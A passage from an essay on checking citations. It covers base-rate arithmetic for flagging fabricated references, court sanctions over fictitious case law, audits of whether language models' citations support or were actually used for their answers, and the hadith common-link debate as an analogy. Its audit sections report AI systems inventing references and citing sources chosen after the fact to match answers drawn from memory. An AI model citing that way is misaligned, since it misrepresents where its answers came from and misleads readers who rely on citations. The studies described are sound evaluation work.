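A short formula gives the share of a tool's flags that are correct at any base rate. Let p be the base rate of fabricated references, r the share of them that the tool flags, and f its false-positive rate. Then

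share of flags that are correct = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · f)

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were fabricated, or 390 in every 100,000. CiteTracer flagged 97% of known fabrications, and a tool that did as well would flag 378 of those 390. If it also flagged 2% of genuine references, close to the rate Tong and colleagues measured for CiteAnchor, it would flag 1,992 of the other 99,610, and only 16% of its flags would be correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 genuine references, and 79% of its flags would be correct.

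The table also includes a lower false-positive rate and a higher fabrication rate. The higher fabrication rate, 2.2%, is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags if 0.39% are fabricated | Correct flags if 2.2% are fabricated | Chance that 50 genuine references produce at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 52% | 64% |
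| 0.1% | 79% | 96% | 5% |
| 0.02% | 95% | 99% | 1% |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, an honest author with 50 references is more likely than not to have at least one flagged. This assumes errors are independent, but real errors cluster on works that indexes cover badly. If a tool failed to find 20% of genuine old books, and 0.39% of references to old books were fabricated, only about 2% of its flags on those references would be correct. A conference or journal that applied the same rule to everyone would therefore wrongly accuse historians far more often than chemists.

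Searching a second index helps if its gaps are different from the first's. If two indexes each missed 2% of genuine works independently, only 0.04% would be missing from both, and about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a book that one journal index lacks is likely to be missing from another, so searching a library catalogue would add more evidence than searching a second journal index.

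### Nonexistence, machine origin and dishonesty

A correct flag shows that the cited work does not exist. It does not show whether a language model invented the work or whether the author who cited it was dishonest.

In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court did not determine where the fictitious citations in a brief came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the defence lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. She accepted that they did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how they got there. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

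Axis Intelligence, which runs a public tracker of AI failures, nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented incidents. Its entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. Axis's rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Axis also requires an exact quotation from the source, but Newsroom America points out that an exact quotation may not support the category assigned to it. Newsroom America could not tell whether software or an editor had made the mistake.

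AI is a likely explanation for an invented case, but people also misremember sources, merge two references into one, or copy a bad reference from someone else.

The lawyer's denial does not settle the question either. The lawyer in *Prososki* also denied using AI, and blamed a cracked laptop screen and hasty copying from the legal database Westlaw. The Nebraska Supreme Court said that copying might explain a handful of slightly wrong citations but not quotations that exist nowhere. According to Divorce.law, a legal website that relies on a local television report, the lawyer later admitted in an affidavit that he had drafted the brief with a generative AI tool.

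On the day of the decision, Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) attributed the filings to AI, though the court had called them only "potentially AI-generated". If the later report is right, the headline was correct, but the judgment did not establish that AI wrote the filings.

An admission, a saved chatbot conversation, or a chatbot's remark left in the text is strong evidence of machine origin. Sometimes a court makes its own finding. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's high court concluded that ChatGPT had generated fake police testimony used in an appeal.

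When such evidence is missing, an incident tracker can record the uncertainty. The AI Incident Database includes a 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG in which only five of 45 citations accurately matched their sources, according to the detection company GPTZero. The database entry describes the pattern as suggestive of an unverified AI research tool but lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

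Dishonesty depends on what the author knew. Someone who pastes a chatbot's reference into a brief may believe it is real, so the best evidence of dishonesty is often what the person does after learning it is fake. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about citing four cases that AI had invented, and for other violations.

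Legal rules against dishonesty can cover more than deliberate deception. Under Nebraska's ban on "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation," the court looks at the effect of a lawyer's conduct and does not require proof of intent to deceive. The court also held in *Prososki* that a lawyer can make a false statement "knowingly" by consciously avoiding the truth or by failing to check the brief adequately. A violation of these rules therefore does not establish that the lawyer set out to mislead the court.

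### What archives, conferences and courts require

arXiv can now ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check text from a language model. As Tay explains, the examples include hallucinated references, a chatbot's comments left in the paper, and placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's paper before arXiv will take it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy in a thread on X and also described it in an interview with *Nature*.

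The policy doesn't require proof of dishonesty, but it does apply to text generated by a language model. A nonexistent reference is strong evidence that nobody checked it, but weaker evidence that a model wrote it. An author who copied the reference from an older paper's bibliography would be just as careless, but might not be covered by the rule as Dietterich stated it.

Tong and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, two leading machine-learning conferences, used automated checks only to flag references for human reviewers to examine. That is sensible when most flags may be wrong.

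Publishers sometimes act on references they cannot verify, without proving that each one is invented. Tay cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Poor indexing is unlikely to explain so many failures. Even if the publisher's searches missed one genuine work in five, 46 genuine references would produce only about nine failures.

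The Nebraska Supreme Court held in *Prososki* that its existing rules cover fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not", so the court needs no evidence about AI. This is better than a rule that depends on whether AI produced the citation, because a court can establish from the brief and the law reports that a lawyer cited a nonexistent case, but it may never learn where the citation came from.

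The court also gave the lawyer a chance to answer. His opponent had filed a motion in August 2025 with a chart of false citations, and the judges questioned him about them at oral argument before ruling in March 2026. A separate opinion supported the sanctions partly because he had received fair notice and offered no plausible good-faith explanation.

The court struck his entire brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. In fairness to his client, it still reviewed the trial record for plain error and found none. In *Smith*, where only two citations were fictitious, it struck just those citations and the related arguments.

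Courts elsewhere have mostly imposed financial penalties. The separate opinion in *Prososki* cites a $5,000 sanction against lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, and a $2,500 sanction that a federal appeals court imposed in 2026. A Missouri court also ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees after he cited 22 fictitious authorities.

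## Whether the source supports the claim and was used

A reference to a real work can still mislead readers about where a statement came from. A source supports a statement if it contains the information the author cites it for. An author or a model used a source if that source contributed to the statement.

Suppose Hartley and Osei did publish their barley article, and found that roots grow deeper in dry summers. A farmer asks a chatbot whether this is true. The model learned the answer in training, from many pages about farming, and would write "yes" whatever its search returned. The search returns ten articles, and the model cites Hartley and Osei because their finding matches its answer. Their article supports the answer, but the model did not use it to reach that answer. If they had found shallower roots, a model that relied on their article would have changed its answer, but this one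 would still have written "yes" and cited another of the ten.

A model can also use a source without citing it, as some hadith transmitters left out the person they had heard a report from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by pages the system retrieved but never cited. This suggests unacknowledged use but doesn't prove it, since the model may have learned those facts in training.

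### Checking support claim by claim

Checkers test each claim separately, because a source may support only part of a sentence. "Drought makes barley roots grow deeper and cuts the yield" contains two claims, and Hartley and Osei, cited for both, may have measured only the roots. The checker splits the text into claims, matches each claim to its citation, fetches the source and finds the relevant passage. It then judges whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Most recent checkers use a language model for this judgement.

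Small choices in these steps affect the results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so those sentences may fail unfairly if the writer meant the citation only for the last one. Its checker also gives a plain yes or no, and a claim fails if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. The checker in *CompareDR* (2026) instead chooses between "supported", "partial", "contradicted", "insufficient material" and "not cited", and is instructed not to treat a failure to obtain the source as a contradiction. This design is better because a paywall is not evidence for or against a claim.

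### Audits of medical answers, news and research reports

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which they describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the program generates questions like those on medical forums, collects each model's answers and sources, and checks every statement against the sources. The team tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from the sources they cited.

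For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers lacked full support. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were, so unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that SourceCheckup agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time, so the true rates could differ by several points.

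The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists instead of a program to assess AI answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The full report by the EBU and BBC found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the others in fewer than 25%. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall 31% isn't typical of any of them. The journalists rated whole answers, so their rates aren't comparable with SourceCheckup's share of unsupported statements.

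Onweller and colleagues audited research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They tested 14 models, all from earlier generations than today's best. For each of the eleven closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But a working link was poor evidence that the page supported the claim, since the cited page supported only 39% of claims for the weakest of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5.

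The team also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

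There is some independent evidence for the first. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three research systems in which several AI agents pass information to one another. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarized all the documents found for a query made mistakes in 62%.

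Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations, not invented facts. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report, and only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material didn't support. In the rest, the material contained the support, but the report did not cite it correctly. A person who checks such a report may find that the cited source doesn't support a claim but another source in the same system does.

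Newer models still overstate what papers contain. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and examined 38 cases in which a system claimed that a paper closely matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of these claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but the results suggest a separate checking step catches many errors that a model makes while writing.

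People misreport sources too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found 46 studies of "quotation errors" in medical writing, meaning references that don't support the author's claim. An earlier review of 28 studies, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. GPT-4o's 30% is not far above the 25.4% for people. Most of the research agents did worse, though Onweller and colleagues' rule of failing uncertain cases makes their test strict.

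Papers by human authors can be checked in the same way. *BibAgent* (2026), which Rao and Callison-Burch cite, is a system of AI agents for detecting miscitations in scientific literature.

### Why use matters if the source supports the claim

Even when a source supports a claim, it matters whether the source was used, because many readers never open it. They take the citation as a sign that someone consulted the research and reported what it said, and they are mistaken if the model chose the article because it agreed with the claim. Use doesn't matter to a farmer who reads Hartley and Osei's article, can judge its methods and knows what other studies found, since he learns the same thing from it however the chatbot found it.

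A simple calculation shows how much evidence is lost. Let a be the chance that a relevant article says "yes" when the true answer is yes, and b the chance that it says "yes" when the true answer is no. If a model reads one article and reports what it says, a "yes" is a/b times as likely when the answer really is yes. Now suppose that the model has already settled on "yes" and can choose among n articles. It needs only one that agrees, so the ratio becomes

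[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.3, and a reader starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely. If the model consulted the cited article before answering, the ratio is 2.7 and the reader should be 73% confident. If the model chose from ten articles to fit its answer, and the articles err independently, the ratio is 1.03 and the reader should be only 51% confident. The cited article supports the claim equally well in both cases, but in the second the model would almost certainly have found a supporting article even if the claim were false.

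Consulting sources first doesn't remove all selection, because a search for "evidence that drought deepens barley roots" will favour articles that support that claim. A model's memory may be very reliable, but then the reader's confidence should rest on the model's record of accuracy and not on the cited article.

### Removing or altering the source

The most direct test of use is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. With access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can measure the effect of source d as

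effect of d = log P(claim | all sources) − log P(claim | all sources except d)

A large drop in probability shows that the source mattered, but a small drop doesn't show that it went unused. Even if the chatbot relied on Hartley and Osei before, it can give the same answer without them if another of the ten barley articles also reports deeper roots, or if it can answer from memory.

Altering the source avoids this problem because the source then gives a different answer from the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six small open models questions, each with five retrieved passages. When a date or number appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that gave the original had answered from memory.

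When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 1037 and cited two passages, although the altered passages gave the date as 1866. When asked about the first iPhone, the same model followed the altered passages and gave the release date as June 29, 1967. That answer is false, but its citation correctly identifies its source.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages. A citation therefore barely helped a reader tell the two apart.

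The measured rate of answering from memory depends heavily on how the researchers alter the text. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading. Fixing this roughly halved the rates. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smaller shifts are the better guide to ordinary use. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model handled the conflict well by reporting the false value, giving the one it remembered, and warning that the source seemed wrong.

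Abbas and colleagues also ran standard support checkers on the answers, but these did no better than chance at telling which answers came from memory and which used the source. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, so the citation passes. That is a good argument for ordinary documents, where memory and source usually agree, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value. A competent checker should have rejected nearly all the answers from memory. The checkers, which were small models trained to judge entailment, failed to detect that the passages contradicted those answers.

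Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, by pasting a phrase from its answer into a source document. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the answer had not originally cited it. They designed the test to provoke such citations, so the 57% does not estimate how often they occur in normal use.

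Khan and Bhuyan repeated this test with smaller models. In one example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The citation evidently depended on the wording, but the model may still have taken its answer from the Ledger article, and the pasted words did make the summary appear to support the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the summary because it was instructed to answer from the passages, and they did not check by hand how often this was the reason.

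They also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it started from, and one did slightly worse. The reward depended only on the answer, not on the source cited, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

### Looking inside the model

Altering sources is slow, because the model has to generate each answer again. Some researchers therefore look in the model's internal activity for signs that it used a source. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compares attention, which carries information from the documents to the word the model is writing, with feed-forward layers, which supply much of what the model learned in training.

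At the moment when the model wrote a citation number, the team calculated four scores:

- how closely the model's state matched the document text that it was attending to
- how much attention went to the very first token of the input, where models seem to gather information
- how strongly the feed-forward layers changed the model's state
- whether attention and the feed-forward layers pushed that state in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same)

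On the larger of two Llama models, the best detector built from FACTUM's scores caught 69% of bad citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were bad. Another language model judged a citation bad if the cited document didn't support the statement. FACTUM therefore tests whether a source supports a claim, even though it examines the citing model's internal activity.

Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations tended to come with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, which they interpret as the model checking the source text against information stored in its weights. If they are right, signs of recall don't show that a source went unused, because a model can draw on the source and its stored information at the same time.

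Abbas and colleagues had the same difficulty. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a random answer from memory than to a random answer from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Their best signal, which compares the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, averaged 0.79, but it mostly detects whether the model can produce the answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the answers, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. At best, 45% of the signal's flags were correct.

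They also describe work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced how one open model cites sources and found that it chose citations based on shallow cues, in parallel with writing the answer. This fits the Heath Ledger example, where the citation changed but the answer stayed the same.

### Matching the answer to training text

If an answer came from memory, the next step is to find where the model learned it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose largest training set contains 3.2 billion documents.

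Because scanning that much text for every answer would take far too long, Liu and colleagues sort every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching phrases and keeps those with many words or rare ones, because a match on "one of the most" would mean little. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by relevance. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds.

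A match shows that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in at least ten documents. The model may have learned the fact from any of them, or from others that worded it differently. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem, and one line of its arithmetic, ending in 210, appeared in the training data. OLMo may have reproduced the line from that data or done the calculation.

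A missing match is also weak evidence, since a model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because each new name interrupts the match. The tool also requires the full training data, which most developers keep private.

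Training data makes it harder to say whether a source was used. The chatbot may have learned about barley roots from Hartley and Osei's article during training, then cited the same article when a search returned it. In that case, altering the retrieved copy would show that the model answered from memory, and the citation would be unfaithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, even though the article contributed to the answer through training. OLMoTrace could show that the article was in the training data, but not that the model learned the answer from it.

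## Chains of transmitters and the common link

A language model has no record of where its facts came from. A hadith has such a record in its isnad, or chain of transmitters, but people could invent an isnad as easily as a saying.

For decades after Muhammad's death in 632, Muslims told stories about him without naming their sources. According to Little, people first demanded sources in the 680s and 690s, around the time of a civil war, and began naming them regularly some time after 718. If a student in 720 asked where a story about the 620s came from, his teacher had to name people from a time when hardly anyone had kept track of sources.

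### How medieval critics tested a chain

A critic asked whether each transmitter was reliable and could have met the one before, whether the chain had gaps, and whether other chains confirmed it.

Many modern accounts stress the first question and the dates needed to answer it, since a man who died in 700 could not have taught one born in 710. Christopher Melchert, in a chapter of *Islam at 250* (Sijpesteijn and Adang, 2020), finds that ninth-century critics hardly used dates. Al-Bukhari (d. 870), who compiled the most respected Sunni collection, also wrote a huge dictionary of transmitters. In a sample of 200 entries, Melchert found no dates of birth, and dates of death in only 6%. Among 717 comments on hadiths in a work by al-Bukhari's pupil al-Tirmidhi, he found only one in which al-Bukhari rejected a hadith because of a date of birth. Al-Bukhari said that ʿAlqama ibn Waʾil could not have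 heard from his father, who had died six months before ʿAlqama was born. Yet in his dictionary, al-Bukhari wrote that ʿAlqama did hear from his father, and told the story of the late birth about ʿAlqama's brother.

Many of the dates were guesses. The sources give five different years for the death of the Syrian jurist al-Awzaʿi, for example. Scholars evidently worked out dates from the chains themselves, by asking who had met whom, so these dates cannot be used to test those chains.

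Critics relied much more on comparison. If three pupils passed on the sayings of one teacher, and one pupil often disagreed with the other two, critics distrusted that pupil. The jurist al-Shafiʿi accepted a report from a single transmitter if that man's other reports usually matched those of his fellow pupils.

Al-Tirmidhi asked al-Bukhari about a legal maxim attributed to Muhammad, "the yield goes with the guaranty". It means that a buyer who returns faulty property keeps whatever it earned in the meantime, because he bore the risk of losing the property. Al-Bukhari rejected the hadith. One of its transmitters had no other known hadith, so nobody could check his reliability. Three other chains seemed to confirm it, but one ran through a man al-Bukhari considered unreliable and another was new to him. The third came from a man who had cited the maxim only in a debate, where he had a motive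 to invent support.

Confirmation also counts for little if one witness has copied another. Al-Bukhari distrusted ʿAtaʾ al-Khurasani because other pupils of ʿAtaʾ's teacher reported that teacher's views differently. Al-Bukhari's own pupil al-Tirmidhi pointed out that the scholar Qatadah agreed with ʿAtaʾ on one ruling, and al-Bukhari replied that Qatadah had probably taken it from ʿAtaʾ. Al-Tirmidhi was not persuaded and called ʿAtaʾ trustworthy.

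Some theologians wanted a stricter rule. Abu al-Hudhayl, of the rationalist Muʿtazili school, asked for twenty witnesses, which hardly any hadith could supply.

### Where false chains came from

People could produce a false chain without meaning to deceive. Suppose a scholar in Kufa, in Iraq, knows the saying about returning a lame horse as something his teachers always held. When a student asks for its source, the scholar infers from the history of his school that the doctrine goes back to Ibn Masʿud, the Companion Kufans took as their patron, and that Ibn Masʿud must have heard it from Muhammad. Another scholar might guess the chain. A third might recite the same names by convention, to indicate that the doctrine is sound and Kufan.

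Harald Motzki trusted chains of transmitters more than most modern historians do. But according to Little, Motzki conceded that an early collector might ask his informant for a source and get "at least, some name", or might fill in the most likely name himself.

Others forged chains deliberately, to win an argument, to support an existing chain, or to get one with fewer links. Schacht suspected that they often took little care. In *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* he lists chains that are identical except that one has Nafiʿ where another has Salim, and concludes that forgers picked any typical member of the group whose doctrine they wanted to project backwards. Little adds that suspiciously many early transmitters are said to have lived to a great age. Forgers needed such long lives to cover a century with two or three names.

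A transmitter could also falsify a chain by leaving someone out, a practice called tadlis. Melchert retells a story in which al-Aʿmash, an eighth-century scholar in Kufa, persuaded Abu Muʿawiya to tell him a hadith that had come through Hisham and Saʿid from the early authority Mujahid. He then passed it on as if he had it directly from Mujahid, removing three people from the chain. The story comes from a Muʿtazili author who collected discreditable tales about hadith scholars, so it may be unfair to al-Aʿmash, but critics agreed that the practice existed. It was hard to detect because a transmitter could say "from Mujahid", which was literally true, instead of "Mujahid told me". An author does much the same when he cites an old book that he knows only from someone else's footnote.

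### Why later chains look better

Schacht believed that chains improved as scholars came to expect more of them. His rule in *A Revaluation of Islamic Traditions* (1949) was "the more perfect the isnad, the later the tradition". Part of his evidence is that scholars shifted from citing Followers to citing Muhammad. This shift had not gone far in a law book by the Iraqi jurist Abu Yusuf (died around 798), which contains 189 hadiths from Muhammad, 372 from Companions and 549 from Followers.

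Schacht also followed individual chains from book to book. The Medinan jurist Malik, who died in the 790s, cites one hadith from Ibn al-Musayyab, who was too young to have known Muhammad. A generation later, al-Shafiʿi's version includes the Companion Abu Hurayra between Ibn al-Musayyab and Muhammad. According to *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence*, someone took Abu Hurayra's name from the chain of a similar hadith. Al-Shafiʿi calls another of Malik's chains interrupted because it cites "several scholars" without naming them, but al-Bukhari has a complete chain for the same hadith. Al-Shafiʿi cannot remember ever hearing a third hadith with a reliable chain, but al-Bukhari has it with an excellent one.

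None of these cases proves forgery. Al-Bukhari searched more widely than al-Shafiʿi and may have found a genuine chain that al-Shafiʿi missed. M. M. Azami, in *On Schacht's Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence*, accuses Schacht of factual mistakes and of misunderstanding how early scholars quoted. If jurists shortened chains when arguing about law, Malik may have known of a Companion even where his book names none.

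That explanation doesn't fit every case. Some of Malik's pupils transmitted one of his hadiths with a complete chain, but the medieval Egyptian jurist al-Tahawi remarked that the most reliable of them transmitted it with a gap. The most likely explanation is that a pupil filled the gap.

Little draws a more cautious conclusion from the same trend. By the early ninth century, critics were rejecting hadiths with broken chains, so a forger had no reason to use one. A hadith with a broken chain is therefore probably older than that. A complete chain may be original or repaired, and a historian can't tell which from its completeness.

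### Finding the common link

Schacht's other idea requires all the chains of a hadith to be laid side by side. An example in *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* comes from a book by al-Shafiʿi, who knew one hadith by three routes:

- Muhammad → Jabir → a man of the Banu Salama → ʿAmr → ʿAbd al-ʿAziz → al-Shafiʿi
- Muhammad → Jabir → Muttalib → ʿAmr → Ibrahim → al-Shafiʿi
- Muhammad → Jabir → Muttalib → ʿAmr → Sulayman → an unnamed person → al-Shafiʿi

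The three routes back from al-Shafiʿi pass through different people until they meet at ʿAmr ibn Abi ʿAmr, which makes him the common link. Jabir and Muhammad also appear in all three, but the routes reach them after ʿAmr.

Schacht explained this shape by imagining a transmitter called N.N. who puts a hadith into circulation and makes up a chain from himself back to a Companion or to Muhammad. Several pupils take the hadith from him and teach it to others, so the chains branch after him, and only this later part of each chain is real. Schacht wrote that a common link in all or most of the chains is "a strong indication" that the hadith originated in N.N.'s time, though he allowed that someone else might have used N.N.'s name.

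Schacht found support in the first route. ʿAmr was Muttalib's freedman, and he thought ʿAmr would hardly have wavered between his own patron and an unnamed man if he had heard the hadith from one of them. But only ʿAbd al-ʿAziz mentions the unnamed man, so the mistake could easily be his rather than ʿAmr's.

Medieval scholars had noticed common links too. Al-Tirmidhi called such hadiths "the traditions of" the transmitter concerned. *The common link theory in hadith*, a thesis that compares Muslim and Western scholarship, traces this awareness to the second Islamic century (roughly 719 to 816). But these critics did not infer forgery from a common link. Under a rule like al-Shafiʿi's, they could accept a hadith that depended on one man if he had proved reliable elsewhere.

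### Inventor, collector or borrowed name

Modern historians disagree about what the common link did, and the date of the hadith depends on the answer. The hadith dates from his lifetime if he invented it, is older if he collected it, and may be younger if other people borrowed his name.

G. H. A. Juynboll, who developed Schacht's idea into a detailed method, regarded the common link as the saying's originator. He thought this man either made up the saying or was the first to put someone else's idea into words, and then invented a path back to Muhammad to give it prestige. To exclude false common links, Juynboll accepted a pupil of the common link as historical only if at least three lines of transmission also met at that pupil, as Motzki explains in *Introduction* (2012), which opens a journal issue on dating methods. He generally rejected lines in which each person told only one other, all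 the way to the collector.

ʿAmr's bundle fails this test because each of his pupils has only one line. Juynboll called such a bundle a "spider" and thought that the book's author, or one of the author's teachers, had made it up. His rule guards against forgery, but it can also reject many genuine transmissions. Most early books are lost, so the surviving lines from a real teacher with many real pupils could easily form a spider.

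Michael Cook doubted that even dense branching was reliable evidence, because transmitters borrowed chains from one another. Suppose that Yusuf invents the lame-horse saying around 780 and claims to have heard it from Zayd, who died in 750. Bakr hears it from Yusuf but does not want to cite a man of his own age, so he also names Zayd as his source. The two chains now meet at Zayd, who never said it, and a historian who trusts the common link will date the saying at least thirty years too early. Bakr also has another motive, because a second chain answers the complaint that only one person reported the saying. Al-Bukhari suspected Qatadah of this kind of borrowing.

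Cook tested the method on hadiths that prophesy political events, because he could date these without their chains. If a prophecy matches events up to a certain point and then goes wrong, it was probably composed around then. Cook compared the dates he got this way with those suggested by the common links and concluded that a common link is not a sound basis for dating.

Andreas Görke re-examined the test. The common link of one prophecy is Qatadah, born around 680, but its content suggests that it arose when he was too young to have invented it. A separate chain leads to Mujahid, who was old enough, but that chain appears in only one collection, so Görke thinks it may be a later addition. He concludes that Qatadah is responsible for the hadith "in the form we have it" and may have used earlier material. This is a reasonable explanation for a discrepancy of about one generation, but it means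 that the common link dates only the surviving version of a story, and the story may be older.

In *Methods of Dating Muslim Traditions* (2001), Motzki rejected the idea that the common link invented the hadith, writing that its premises "can hardly withstand criticism". He thought the common links were the first systematic collectors and professional teachers. Before them, one person told another in private. A collector then taught the story to a class and, when his students asked, named the one person who had told him. This produces a single line before the collector and many branches after him without any forgery. The shape of a bundle therefore cannot show whether the common link invented the hadith or collected it.

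Little accepts that point but thinks the history of the isnad weakens Motzki's case. Most common links were active in the eighth century. By the time they regularly had to name their sources, the people who had told them these stories had died, so nobody could ask them where the stories came from. Motzki accepted this chronology. The names furthest back are therefore likely to be guesses, and the common link could easily have misremembered or misstated even his own informant. Little concludes that historians can seldom trace a hadith further back than its common link, but this does not show that the common link made it up.

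Juynboll, Motzki and Görke agree more about the wording. All three attribute the wording that the surviving versions share to the common link, because people at that time mostly retold stories in their own words.

Azami defends the chains as a whole, arguing that the transmitters of a hadith were often too numerous, and lived too far apart, to have agreed on a forgery. Borrowing needs no agreement, since Bakr can copy Yusuf without Yusuf's knowledge. But Azami's argument still makes it hard to believe that dozens of pupils in different cities all borrowed the same teacher's name. It is much weaker for the part of the chain before the common link, which often has only one transmitter per generation. Motzki answered Cook by comparing the texts as well as the names.

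### Authors of references and sources of datasets

An editor can check the barley reference the way a hadith critic checks a chain of transmitters, by asking whether M. Hartley and D. Osei exist, whether they were working on crops in 2019, and whether they have ever written together. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in invented references match known authors less often than those in real ones, so the check is worth making. If the only D. Osei in the field died in 1990, the reference is almost certainly wrong, though articles occasionally appear after an author's death.

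Finding the authors proves much less, because models also attach real people's names to invented works. The editor can compare the claim with other reports from the same source, as al-Bukhari did. If Osei keeps a full list of his publications, the article should be on it.

The comparison needs a record that doesn't derive from the reference. *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* describes a chain naming a supposed Companion whom the biographical dictionaries list only as a late member of the next generation. Later dictionaries do list a Companion of that name, but he appears in no chains. Someone may have created the entry to explain a faulty chain. An index may likewise have generated an online profile for "D. Osei" from the barley reference alone.

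The common link can help trace datasets. Suppose five companies sell restaurant reviews, each labeled "written by people", and a buyer asks each company who its supplier is, then asks those suppliers for theirs. If all five trails lead to one file that one person uploaded in 2024, the buyer has only one independent source for that claim.

The buyer still doesn't know where the reviews came from, and each side of the hadith dispute suggests a possible answer. The uploader may have generated them with a model, as Juynboll would suspect, or gathered them from diners, as Motzki would suggest. Some of the companies may have got their reviews elsewhere and cited the file as their source because it was well known, as Cook would object. The buyer needs evidence from before the upload, such as the restaurants' own records of the reviews.

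### Why polished metadata proves little

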